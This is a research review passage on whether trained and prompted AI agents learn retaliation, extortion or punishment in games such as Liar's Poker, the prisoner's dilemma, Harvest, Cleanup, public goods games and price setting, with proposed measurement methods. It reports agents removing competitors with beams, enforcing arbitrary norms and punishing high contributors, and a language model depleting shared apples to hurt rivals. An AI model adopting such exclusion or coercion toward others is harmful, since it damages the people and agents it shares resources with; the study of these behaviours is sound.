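In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained new agents to exploit saved copies of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In the three-player version, the new agents won about 1.0 unit per round against a copy saved after 10,000 training steps but only about 0.25 against much later copies, so the main agent had become harder to exploit. Dewey and colleagues treat these scores as lower bounds on exploitability, but new agents with hidden layers four times as large did no better.

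In the prisoner's dilemma, the curve could well go the other way at first. If Weis and colleagues are right, agents become easier to extort as they learn to adapt. It is less clear whether they can still be extorted once they cooperate with each other. A new agent might be able to do it, because they still need to adapt to the random strategies in the pool, but Weis and colleagues tested extortion only on an agent trained against random strategies.

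The new agents also need the same training budget and method at every checkpoint, or a rise in the curve might reflect better exploiters instead of an easier target. Each point requires at least one full training run, and several for a reliable average, so this probe takes far more compute than a retaliation signal like CURB's. But it can reveal a weakness that no agent in the training pool has yet exploited.

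### Does this cooperation rest on threats?

The agents' cooperation arguably depends on threats. According to Weis and colleagues, each agent learns to cooperate because the other's strategy lowers its reward if it refuses, and cooperation disappears when the conditions for extortion are removed. The final agents must also respond to their opponents' actions, since unconditional cooperators would do badly against most of the random strategies. If the final agents would defect against a partner that stopped cooperating, their cooperation is backed by a threat.

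The argument against calling these agents extortionate is that extortion appears in their history but not in their final behavior. Two agents that cooperate in every round share the gains equally, so neither is extorting the other. Evolutionary game theory has a similar pattern. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion can't be the end point of evolution but can help cooperation get started. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) finds that a player who holds out for fairness can lead an adapting extorter to a fair outcome, even without evolution.

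The equal split rules out extortion in the final outcome, but neither the split nor the training history can establish whether the agents would still retaliate. An agent might check early in the game whether its opponent reciprocates and then cooperate whatever happens, at which point it would no longer be threatening anyone. Such an agent could still retaliate against a forced defection in round 5 but would not retaliate against one in round 60, so a tester would have to try both.

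## Grid-world games with a punishment beam

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can hurt its partner only by defecting, which a selfish agent might do anyway. Some grid-world games, such as Gathering and CleanUp-lite, also give agents a beam for hurting others. In the larger games Harvest and Cleanup, the beam fines its target or temporarily removes it from the game. In the best-documented case, agents seem to fire the beam mainly to get rid of competitors.

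### Harvest and Cleanup

In Harvest, agents walk around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow back only near other apples. In the version in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), an empty spot with more than four apples within two squares has a 10% chance of growing a new one at each step. With one or two apples nearby, the chance is 1%. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, they strip whole patches, which then stay bare until the episode ends.

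CleanUp-lite is a small two-player version of Cleanup. In both, apples grow only while a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough, and an agent can free-ride by picking apples while others clean. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes how Edward Hughes and colleagues checked these incentives in 2018. They made some agents unable to clean, gave the others a small reward for the group's success, and compared groups with different mixes of the two types. Agents earned more when everyone cleaned than when nobody did, but an agent whose partners all cleaned earned more by free-riding.

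The beam's effects differ between versions. In the Cleanup game that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes, firing subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, and can also remove the target from play for 25 steps. In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest game, the beam removes the target for 25 steps but doesn't directly reduce either agent's reward. The shooter loses only the time it spends aiming.

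### Why agents fire

An agent can gain from removing a competitor, as in Gathering, whatever the competitor has done. A beam that only deducts points from its target benefits a selfish shooter only if it changes what the target does later. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) uses such a beam in its Clean Up game, where a shot takes 4 points from the shooter and 40 from the target. Regular use of this kind of beam would therefore be better evidence of punishment than regular use of one that removes competitors.

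Agents fire some shots at random while exploring. Perolat and colleagues' agents have eight actions, and the share of random moves falls from 100% to 10% during training. Twelve agents that never fired on purpose would still fire about 1,500 times in a 1,000-step episode at the start of training and about 150 times at the end. Freezing the policies and switching exploration off removes these shots. Actor-critic agents normally draw each move from learned probabilities, so a tester may still see some accidental shots from them.

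### Beam use by selfish agents in Harvest

Perolat and colleagues trained independent deep Q-learners, each rewarded only for the apples it collected. The researchers measured the beam's effects with a "peace" score, the average number of agents not temporarily removed from the game by a hit. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so in a 1,000-step episode, a one-point drop in the score means about 40 more hits.

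For roughly the first 900 episodes, hits became rarer. The researchers say the agents found no benefit in firing and learned not to, but the agents were also making fewer random moves, which would have reduced hits too. The agents then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map. At the worst point they gathered less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

Around episode 1,500, agents began removing each other when apples were very scarce, and later did so when apples were more plentiful too. Exploration can't explain the increase in removals, because the share of random moves never rose. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were picking at any one time. With the beam disabled, agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the outcome as sustainability achieved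 by excluding competitors rather than by voluntary restraint.

Punishment is an unlikely explanation for why agents fired the beam in this experiment. After 3,000 episodes, agents whose policy used the beam earned more than agents whose policy did not, regardless of how many other agents used it. Firing was therefore profitable even if the target never changed its behaviour.

The agents also couldn't have retaliated against a particular agent for its earlier behaviour, because each chose its move from the current image alone, and all other agents appeared in the same red. An agent could react to what another was doing at that moment, but it couldn't recognise the one that had stripped a patch earlier.

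In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over part of the map, kept others out with the beam, and picked apples sustainably there, while the other agents exhausted most of the remaining area. It earned more than they did.

Defending a territory is closer to retaliation, because an agent that stays away doesn't get hit. But the defender would be punishing intruders for coming too close, whether or not they took too many apples. The experiment also doesn't show whether the other agents learned to stay away or just kept getting removed. If they had learned to stay away, hits at the border would have become rare over training.

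### Falling counts in 2026

In the most recent counts, from June 2026, beam use fell during training. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 500-step episodes of Cleanup and Harvest, with a beam that moves its target to a random starting point. In Cleanup, shots fell to between 50 and 100 per episode, compared with about 200 cleaning actions. In Harvest, shots fell close to zero for all but two of the algorithms, and the apples lasted to the end of the episode.

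The agents probably stopped firing because it was rarely useful, though a threat that worked could also produce few shots and a healthy orchard. Xu and colleagues trained all the agents towards a shared objective that combined everyone's rewards, so an agent had little reason to drive others away from apples or to free-ride. In Cleanup, the group still fired once every five to ten steps, which might be leftover randomness or a way of moving teammates around. Xu and colleagues don't report which agents were hit.

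These results are therefore consistent with the rise that Perolat and colleagues found. Selfish agents fired more as they learned that removing competitors was profitable, while agents with a shared objective had no competitors to remove. Neither study shows whether agents mainly shot those that overused or neglected the shared resource.

Counting shots can also miss retaliation that doesn't use the beam. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on new versions of both games without training them on either. In its version of Harvest, where a hit sends the target back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps, every team exhausted the apples.

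When Claude Opus 5.5 played against four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others". This hurt its rivals and was a response to their behaviour, but its stated reason was purely selfish. In another game, it identified the rival that was stripping the most patches and wrote that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it". This looks more like punishment, because the agent singled out an offender and judged the shots by whether the offence stopped. However, this is only one note, and Guo and colleagues do not report shot counts.

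### When designers supply the motive

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises earlier work on Cleanup as showing that agents learn to punish free-riders when designers combine the beam with another mechanism, such as reputation or public sanctions. These mechanisms change what the agents are rewarded for, so it is unclear how much of the punishment the agents had to learn themselves.

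*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest example, and it uses two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents can replant berries in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. A modified Cleanup game has two kinds of pollution, and the agents have to concentrate on the same one. An agent's colour shows the work it did last, and it turns grey if it eats without working. The first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards lowers its reward by 10 and removes it for another 25 steps.

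Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier and a bonus:

1. Whenever one agent has another in range and is able to fire, all agents learn what it saw and whether it fired.
2. From these records, each agent trains its classifier to predict whether the group would fire in a given situation.
3. If the agent fires when its classifier predicts a shot, it gets a bonus. If it fires when the classifier predicts none, it pays a penalty twice as large.

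In the Cleanup game, the bonus was 1, the same as the reward for an apple. The agents therefore earned a reward directly for firing in line with the group, and only had to learn whom the group fired at.

Across 20 training runs in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in Cleanup, agents with this system coordinated better and earned more on average than ordinary learners. They fired about as often as ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Cleanup, so the improvement did not come from avoiding fines. In Allelopathic Harvest, Vinitsky and colleagues also compared how likely agents were to get hit while they were grey and while they had the colour of the most common berry. The system strengthened the sanctions against agents that departed from the group's pattern.

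Agents can enforce a bad pattern. Half of them preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If early random play favours blue, the classifiers learn to label it as approved.

The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers partway through. When they let training continue in Cleanup, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason they give is that once punishment has stopped all free-riding, the classifier gets no more examples of what happens to free-riders and may forget them, so free-riding can return.

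McKee and colleagues rewarded something else. Their agents lose reward if they clean less than the group average, and a little if they clean more:

extra reward = −α × (shortfall below the average) − β × (excess above the average),

with α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. They compared groups in which agents could tell each other apart, and so knew who had cleaned, with anonymous groups. Agents in the identifiable groups cleaned more, earned more, and took turns at the river. Groups of human players showed the same differences.

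The agents could fine each other with a beam, but this result doesn't require the beam. Even if nobody fires, an agent loses at least 2.4 for each unit it cleans below the average. More cleaning in a game with a punishment beam is therefore not evidence that agents learned to punish.

Other designs build in different parts of the behaviour. Melting Pot, a test suite that Joel Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, places the agents under test among background agents that are already trained, some with extra reward for zapping. In 2019, Tom Eccles and colleagues trained "reciprocators" by rewarding them for matching how helpful the others were. Lerer and Peysakhovich built in the most, by writing the retaliation rule themselves.

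| Agents | What the designers supplied | What was left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | the beam | whether, when and at whom to fire |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | the beam and a reward for firing in line with the group | whom the group fires at |
| McKee and colleagues | the beam and a reward for cleaning as much as others | when to clean, and any use of the beam |
| Melting Pot background agents | the beam and, for some, a reward for firing | how to hit others |
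| Eccles and colleagues' reciprocators | a reward for matching others' helpfulness | how to help, and how to withhold help |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents | the rule for when to retaliate and for how long | the two policies it switches between |

Only the agents in the first row had no added motive, and they appear to have learned exclusion instead of punishment.

### Comparing firing rates

To test whether an agent fires in response to free-riding, a tester can compare how often it fires at others after they free-ride and after they contribute. The rate should be shots divided by opportunities to shoot. Vinitsky and colleagues count an opportunity whenever the agent's beam is ready and another agent is in range.

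The comparison also has to hold distance and the number of nearby apples equal. Free-riders spend most of their time among the apples, where an agent that fires only to remove competitors would also fire most often. The comparison by colour has this problem too, because agents in those games turn grey by eating. Comparing the results with ordinary learners' results, as Vinitsky and colleagues do, reduces the problem but may not remove it.

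The following counts are invented. They describe one agent in Cleanup, with every target at the same distance:

| Where the target is | What the target did recently | Opportunities | Shots | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among apples | free-rode | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Among apples | cleaned | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| At the river | free-rode | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| At the river | cleaned | 800 | 16 | 2% |
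| Both places together | free-rode | 1,000 | 182 | 18.2% |
| Both places together | cleaned | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

The agent fires when there are apples to compete for, and in each place it treats free-riders and cleaners exactly alike. Because free-riders are usually near apples, it fires at them more than three times as often overall as at cleaners, so the totals make it seem to punish free-riding.

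With more places and distances, the tester can combine the comparisons into one number:

matched difference = Σ (share of all opportunities in group k) × (rate after free-riding − rate after cleaning, in group k),

where each group k contains opportunities with similar distances and similar numbers of apples. Here the matched difference is 0. If the agent instead fired at 30% of free-riders and 10% of cleaners among the apples, it would be 0.55 × 20, or 11 percentage points. Some groups will contain very few shots, like the two at free-riders by the river, so the tester needs many episodes.

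The matched rate tests whether the shooter responds to the targets' conduct, but the raw rate still matters for what the targets learn, because it helps measure the incentive they face. In the invented example, an agent that moves from the orchard to the river gets hit less often, so the shots make cleaning more attractive even though the shooter doesn't respond to who is cleaning. Vinitsky and colleagues make a similar point about car horns, which can change how people drive even if the driver who honks doesn't mean it as a reprimand.

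A matched difference of 0 can also mean that the shooter didn't know who had cleaned. Agents see only part of the map, and an agent without memory forgets whatever has left its view. The tester should count only cases where the shooter saw the target's earlier behaviour or could infer it from a visible mark such as colour.

### Replacing the target with a script

Matching can't rule out every other difference between free-riders and contributors. They might approach from different directions, for example, or arrive at different times. A stronger test is to control the target directly:

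1. Freeze all the trained policies and replace one agent with a script.
2. In half the trials, have the script clean the river in view of the agent under test. In the other half, have it pick apples there instead.
3. Bring the scripted agent to the same spot in both cases, with the same apples around it and the same distance from the agent under test.
4. Count the shots at it over the next 50 steps or so, and repeat from many starting positions.
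5. Have the scripted free-rider start cleaning, and check whether the shots stop.

This is the grid-world version of the forced-deviation test. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, the tester can run an even simpler version by changing only the target's colour. The scripts should replay movements recorded from trained agents where possible, since an agent might fire at a clumsy script only because it has never seen anything move that way.

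If the agent does fire more at free-riders, the tester still has to find out whether this deters them, which depends on the beam. With a fine of 50, one extra hit per episode outweighs any gain from free-riding of less than 50 apples. With the Harvest beam, each hit takes away only 25 of the target's 1,000 steps. If overharvesting gave an agent 20% more apples, and apples came in at a steady rate, it would take seven extra hits per episode to cancel the gain. The tester can measure the effect by running both scripts for whole episodes, with the beam on and off, and comparing the scripted agent's total reward.

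## Public goods games with costly punishment

In a public goods game with a punishment stage, players can give up some of their own payoff to lower someone else's. They gain nothing directly from doing so, unlike an agent that removes a competitor with its beam. People still punish readily in these games, but in the studies below, learning agents took up punishment only when designers rewarded them for punishing or wrote the punishment rule themselves.

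### One round with four players

Four players get 20 tokens each and simultaneously decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. The players then see all the contributions and can assign punishment points to each other. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target. Cleanup poses the same contribution dilemma on a map.

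Suppose A, B and C contribute everything and D contributes nothing. The pot of 60 becomes 96, or 24 for each of the four players. A and B then each assign D three punishment points.

| Player | Contribution | Tokens kept | Share of pot | Paid for punishing | Lost to punishment | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
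| D | 0 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 18 | 26 |

If D had contributed too, all four would have earned 32 tokens. D gained 12 tokens by free-riding but lost 18 to punishment, so D would have done better to contribute.

In a single round, though, a self-interested player would never carry out this punishment. The contributions are already in the pot, so A would spend three tokens and gain nothing. D can predict this and ignore the threat. Without punishment, contributing a token costs 1 and returns 0.4 whatever the others do, so nobody contributes and all four end up with 20. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoning extends to any known number of rounds.

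If there is no known last round, punishing can benefit the punisher. If D responds by contributing 20 tokens in the next round, A receives 8 tokens after spending 3. But C also receives 8 without spending anything. Each player would rather leave the punishing to somebody else, and if they all do, D goes unpunished. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

### How people punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a different price for punishment in this game. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings, and the punisher's cost rose from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten. Three points from one punisher would have cost the punisher 4 tokens and cut D's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, just enough to make free-riding worse than contributing.

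Each group played ten rounds with the punishment stage and ten without. The groups stayed together in some sessions, while in others the computer reshuffled 24 people into new groups after every round. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the last round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment, and 82.5% of people in the stable groups contributed their whole endowment in the last round.

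The reshuffled groups help explain why people punish. Sigmund (2007) points out that punishers who will never meet the target again know that only others will benefit if the target's behaviour improves. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free-riders. An agent that learns only from its own payoff has no such motive. If it still punishes after training in reshuffled groups, the tester should look for leftover exploration or a reward for punishing.

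Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the version in the worked example with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some cities people punished almost only free-riders, but in others they were just as harsh towards players who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. Herrmann and colleagues call punishing these players antisocial punishment.

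Average contributions in the punishment game were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90. They ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. In five of the 16 cities, the punishment stage did not significantly raise contributions.

One likely motive for antisocial punishment is revenge. Players did not learn who had punished them, but a free-rider could guess that it was the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues therefore measured how the punishment people dealt out varied with the punishment they had received in the previous round, holding the contributions of both punisher and target constant. In the pooled data from all the cities, people who had received more punishment punished antisocially more. Individually, seven cities showed a clear effect, two a weak one and seven none.

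Herrmann and colleagues suggest other explanations besides revenge that also fit. Some punishers may want to finish ahead of others, resent players who make them look selfish, or dislike anyone who stands out. Some may be trying to get players who already contribute a decent amount to give more.

### Punishment among learning agents

Studies of artificial agents differ in whether the agents decide for themselves when to punish. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the agents learned only whether to cooperate. The 10,000 Q-learners were placed on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In the main experiments, every cooperator had a 20% chance each round of fining all its defecting neighbours, at a cost to itself for each fine. The study can therefore show how punishment affects cooperation, but not whether agents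 would learn to punish.

Without fines, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When fining cost the punisher little, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the fine. When each fine cost the punisher 0.4, compared with a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation, cooperation died out with fines of 0.62 or less and recovered with fines of 0.63 or more. Agents could avoid the expense of punishing only by defecting, so weak, expensive punishment led to less cooperation than no punishment.

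The fines did not come from training, but these agents did learn one response that resembles retaliation, which was to withdraw cooperation. In a run that Zhao and colleagues examined closely, the agents came to prefer cooperating if at least two of the five players in their neighbourhood, themselves included, had cooperated, and defecting otherwise.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, let the agents choose. Populations of five deep Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, a separate network in each agent decided whether to punish. Punishing cost 10 and took 3 from the target, but the designers refunded some of the cost if the target had just defected. They tried two sizes of refund:

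| Refund for punishing a defector | Punisher's net payoff if target defected | Punisher's net payoff if target cooperated | What the populations learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | −10 | not to punish, and cooperation failed |
| 12 | +2 | −10 | to punish defectors, and cooperation spread |

With the larger refund, punishing a defector brings a net gain in reward whatever the defector does next. The agents learned whom to punish, but the designers built in the incentive to do it, much as Vinitsky and colleagues did with their bonus for firing in line with the group.

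The smaller refund tests whether agents will bear a cost in order to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi had hoped reputation would make up for that cost. Punishing a defector raised an agent's public score, and in some populations agents chose their partners by that score. Still, no population learned to punish, and Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner choice don't solve the second-order free-rider problem for these learners.

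Their set-up was unfavourable to punishment, though. A punisher gave up 3 to take 3 from a defector, whereas the students in the 16 cities gave up only 1 to do the same. In the version where players punish their own partners, the network that chose between cooperating and defecting received only the two players' last moves as input, so an agent could not react to a fine in the next round. Fines could change its behaviour only gradually, through updates to the network. A Q-learner with a horizon of a few rounds has little chance of discovering a benefit that might come many episodes after the punisher's immediate loss.

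In the runs with the larger refund, when players punished their own partners, they at first punished often and punished many cooperators. From about episode 140 they increasingly punished defectors instead. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350, and punishment then fell because few defectors were left.

Random moves can complicate these counts. The punishment network's exploration rate never dropped below 20%, so with two options, about one decision in ten would be a random punishment.

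Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, went back to a designed rule, which works in three steps:

1. Each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt its own reward most.
2. If the network gives the other agent's actual action a higher probability than it would have under a random choice, the action counts as a defection.
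3. The agent fines the defector in proportion to that probability. A formula makes fines less frequent if earlier ones have failed to reduce defections.

The agents learn to recognise defection, but the formula determines when and how hard they punish it. No agent can keep more of its payoff by leaving punishment to others, so the design removes the second-order free-rider problem instead of having the agents learn to solve it.

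Tang and colleagues tested the rule in a public goods game with five players, who each contribute one token or nothing to a pot that triples. Contributing costs 1 and returns 0.6, a loss of 0.4. If the other four players each fine a free-rider δ, contributing is the better choice when 4δ > 0.4, so any fine above 0.1 should be enough. In the experiments, agents cooperated fully with fines of 0.3 or more. A fine of 0.2 worked only if the punisher's cost was no higher than 0.4.

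Tang and colleagues' comparison agents are more informative about whether punishment emerges by itself. The team added a punishing action to several existing learning methods, including LOLA, and trained the agents in four grid games. Most of these agents never learned to use the action effectively. Under one method, which rewards agents for joining in the group's sanctions, both players of the Coin Game ended up punishing everything, so neither learned to collect coins. Apart from such descriptions of behaviour, the comparison relies on the group's total reward, so it can't rule out that some agents punished defectors too weakly to change their behaviour.

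### Language models with the option to punish

Language models can choose whether to punish, but researchers have mostly tested them without training them in these games. Their choices therefore reflect general training and the prompt rather than experience of how punishing affects their payoffs.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions each received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing one another. Each token spent either raised another member's payoff by 1 or lowered it by 3. The table compares some of the results with those of an earlier experiment with people.

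| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every model trained to reason step by step contributed less on average than every model that was not. They did not all free-ride, however, since o3-mini with medium reasoning always contributed more than 5 tokens. These models are now old, so the result may not hold for their successors.

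People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Groups of models lose few tokens this way, because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens. The ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't show whether the models aimed their few punishments at free-riders.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a series of simpler games and another model write strategic lessons from the results. They then added these lessons to the prompts for a ten-round public goods game with punishment. The lessons lowered average payoffs by 27.4%. Many of the models' explanations showed that they had concluded from the short early games that cooperation was hopeless. One model cited the lessons as its reason for punishing the lowest contributor, but it had read this rule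 in its prompt, and no training had changed its weights.

In the same game without lessons, letting players communicate raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the endowment but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoffs to exploitation and punishment of the players who had signalled that they would cooperate. Measuring only contributions can therefore make a punishment stage look more successful than it is.

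### The slope of punishment on contribution

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated the experiment of Herrmann and colleagues with six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. A punishment stage raises people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. It lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32. To find out whom the models were punishing, Teo calculated how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed:

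targeting slope = Σ (c − c̄)(p − p̄) / Σ (c − c̄)²,

where c is a player's contribution, p is the punishment it received, and c̄ and p̄ are the averages. The slope is negative if low contributors receive more punishment. The table applies it to four invented rules for one punisher, who contributes 10 tokens:

| Rule | Points for a target who contributes 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Punish low contributors | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −0.2 |
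| Punish high contributors | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | +0.2 |
| Punish everyone equally | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Punish anyone who differs from oneself | 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 | 0 |

The slope can also show whether free-riding is profitable. In the four-player game, a player gains 0.6 by keeping an extra token and loses 3 for each point of punishment received. Contributing is therefore more profitable when the slope for the total punishment a player receives is below −0.2. If one punisher followed the first rule, the target would neither gain nor lose by free-riding, and a second such punisher would make free-riding unprofitable.

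The last two rules have the same slope, although one punishes indiscriminately and the other enforces conformity. A tester can tell them apart by fitting separate slopes for targets who contributed less than the punisher and targets who contributed more. Herrmann and colleagues split their data at the punisher's own contribution for a similar reason.

This division also matters for antisocial punishment. People who punish antisocially tend to punish the highest contributors less. *The cost of noise* reports, from another set of human experiments, a coefficient of −0.14 per unit contributed for antisocial punishment and −0.46 for punishment of free-riders. A population can therefore punish antisocially and still have a negative slope, although Teo treats a positive slope as the sign of antisocial punishment.

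Teo's results for the six models were:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round only | Correlation of punishment received with punishment dealt next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the models punished high contributors more, and only the largest clearly punished low contributors more. Teo argues that punishing high contributors can't be revenge because it appears in the first round, before anyone has received punishment. It does appear then in the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors more in that round.

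If Teo counted points from all three other players, the largest model's slope of −0.25 is steep enough to make free-riding unprofitable, yet the model's contributions didn't rise. Teo also finds that these models hardly adjust their play to what happens during a game, so punishment may have given them a reason to contribute that they never acted on.

Teo offered the same sanction under four names ("punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points") and found that the slope changed substantially with the wording. Contributions also changed, with the 14-billion-parameter model contributing an average of 5.9 tokens in the last round under one name and 10.7 under another. A slope measured with one prompt may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in general, so testers should try several wordings and report the range.

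Teo's program also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not find a number in a model's reply. This could distort the slope, although Teo expects the effect to be small. If the failures were random, a failure rate of 30% would shrink every slope by 30%. If they were more common for some contributions than for others, they could create a slope where the model has none. Leaving these replies out would prevent the shrinkage but might not prevent the false slope.

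Estimating the slope also requires contributions to vary. Once everybody contributes the same amount, the formula divides zero by zero, even if a strong threat is keeping contributions up. A tester can restore the variation by replacing one player with a script that contributes a random amount each round. The scripted player's contributions then also don't depend on earlier punishment.

### The correlation between punishment received and dealt

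In the last column of the table, Teo tests for revenge by correlating the punishment players received in one round with the punishment they dealt out in the next. The correlations lie between −0.13 and +0.12, and Teo concludes that the models don't retaliate.

But the models may have had no chance to retaliate. Teo's published punishment prompt lists what each player contributed in the current round and explains the cost of a sanction, but it omits how much punishment the model received in the previous round. A model given only this prompt can't retaliate for that punishment, so the correlation should be close to zero. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents have the same limitation, since their punishment networks receive only the last moves in the prisoner's dilemma.

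Even when players do know what they received, a simple correlation can hide revenge. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the average punishment that people dealt and received per round:

| Contribution | Punishment dealt | Punishment received |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| Below average | 0.47 | 1.20 |

High contributors punish more and are punished less. If people keep these roles from round to round, the correlation between punishment received and punishment given will be negative across the whole group even if nobody reacts to being punished, and this could cancel out real retaliation by low contributors. Pooling several groups can produce the opposite error. If everyone in one group punishes heavily and nobody in another does, the correlation is positive even without retaliation.

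A regression can correct for much of this:

punishment dealt = a + b × (punishment received last round) + c × (own contribution) + d × (target's contribution).

The coefficient b estimates retaliation with both contributions held fixed, which is essentially how Herrmann and colleagues measured it. The tester should add a separate constant for each group to allow for groups that punish more in general.

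A positive b could still have a cause other than revenge. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* points out that players who don't know who punished them can't target their revenge precisely, and proposes that they punish to improve their profit relative to others. A player with that goal would have more reason to punish after losing tokens, whether to punishment or bad luck.

Players can also retaliate outside the punishment stage by contributing less. Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute and found that its contribution changed by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each one-token change in theirs, close to the range for people who cooperate conditionally. Withholding contributions hurts the whole group, including those who did nothing wrong, but it costs the player nothing and can discourage free-riding. A correlation between two amounts of punishment would not detect this form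 of retaliation.

An experiment can settle more than a regression. The tester freezes the agent, or fixes the model and its prompt, and presents the same contributions many times while changing one fact:

| What the agent learns about the last round | What a rise in its punishment would suggest |
|---|---|
| It lost no tokens | (baseline) |
| It lost 6 tokens by chance | an attempt to catch up with the others |
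| It lost 6 tokens to an unknown punisher | retaliation, if the rise is larger than after a chance loss |
| It lost 6 tokens to player B | revenge on B, if the extra punishment goes mainly to B |

The tester should record the agent's next contribution as well as its punishments, and change which player is B between trials so that a preference for one label isn't mistaken for revenge.

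## Language-model agents: price wars, stated threats and internal probes

The language models in the public goods games were prompted, with no training on what punishment would earn them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. The models learned to match a rival's price cuts, but not to fight a price war that would have earned them more. Testers can look for retaliation in a language model's written reasoning and internal activations as well as in its prices.

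### Training a language model to set prices

In each round the model reads the rules and the prices of the last eight rounds, then replies with a price. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Others used Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model plays eight 16-round games that differ only in the prices it happens to sample.
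2. For each price, the program adds up the seller's profits from that round onwards, discounted by 0.9 per round.
3. It compares this total with the average for the same round across the eight games. Prices with above-average totals become more likely, and the others less likely.

If all eight totals are equal, the model gets no signal to change.

Tran and Yu then froze each policy, paired it with a copy of itself, and ran a forced-deviation test. They duplicated the running market, cut one seller's price by 10% for one round in the duplicate, and let both versions continue with the same random numbers, so any later difference between the two is due to the cut. A response of 1 means the rival matches the cut in full. A seller that maximises only its current profit would have a response of 0.29 to 0.44, so only a larger response suggests retaliation.

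Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than the monopoly price and earned 13% of the Nash profit. After training against copies of itself, it charged its cost plus 0.50, close to the Nash markup of 0.47, and ignored its rival.

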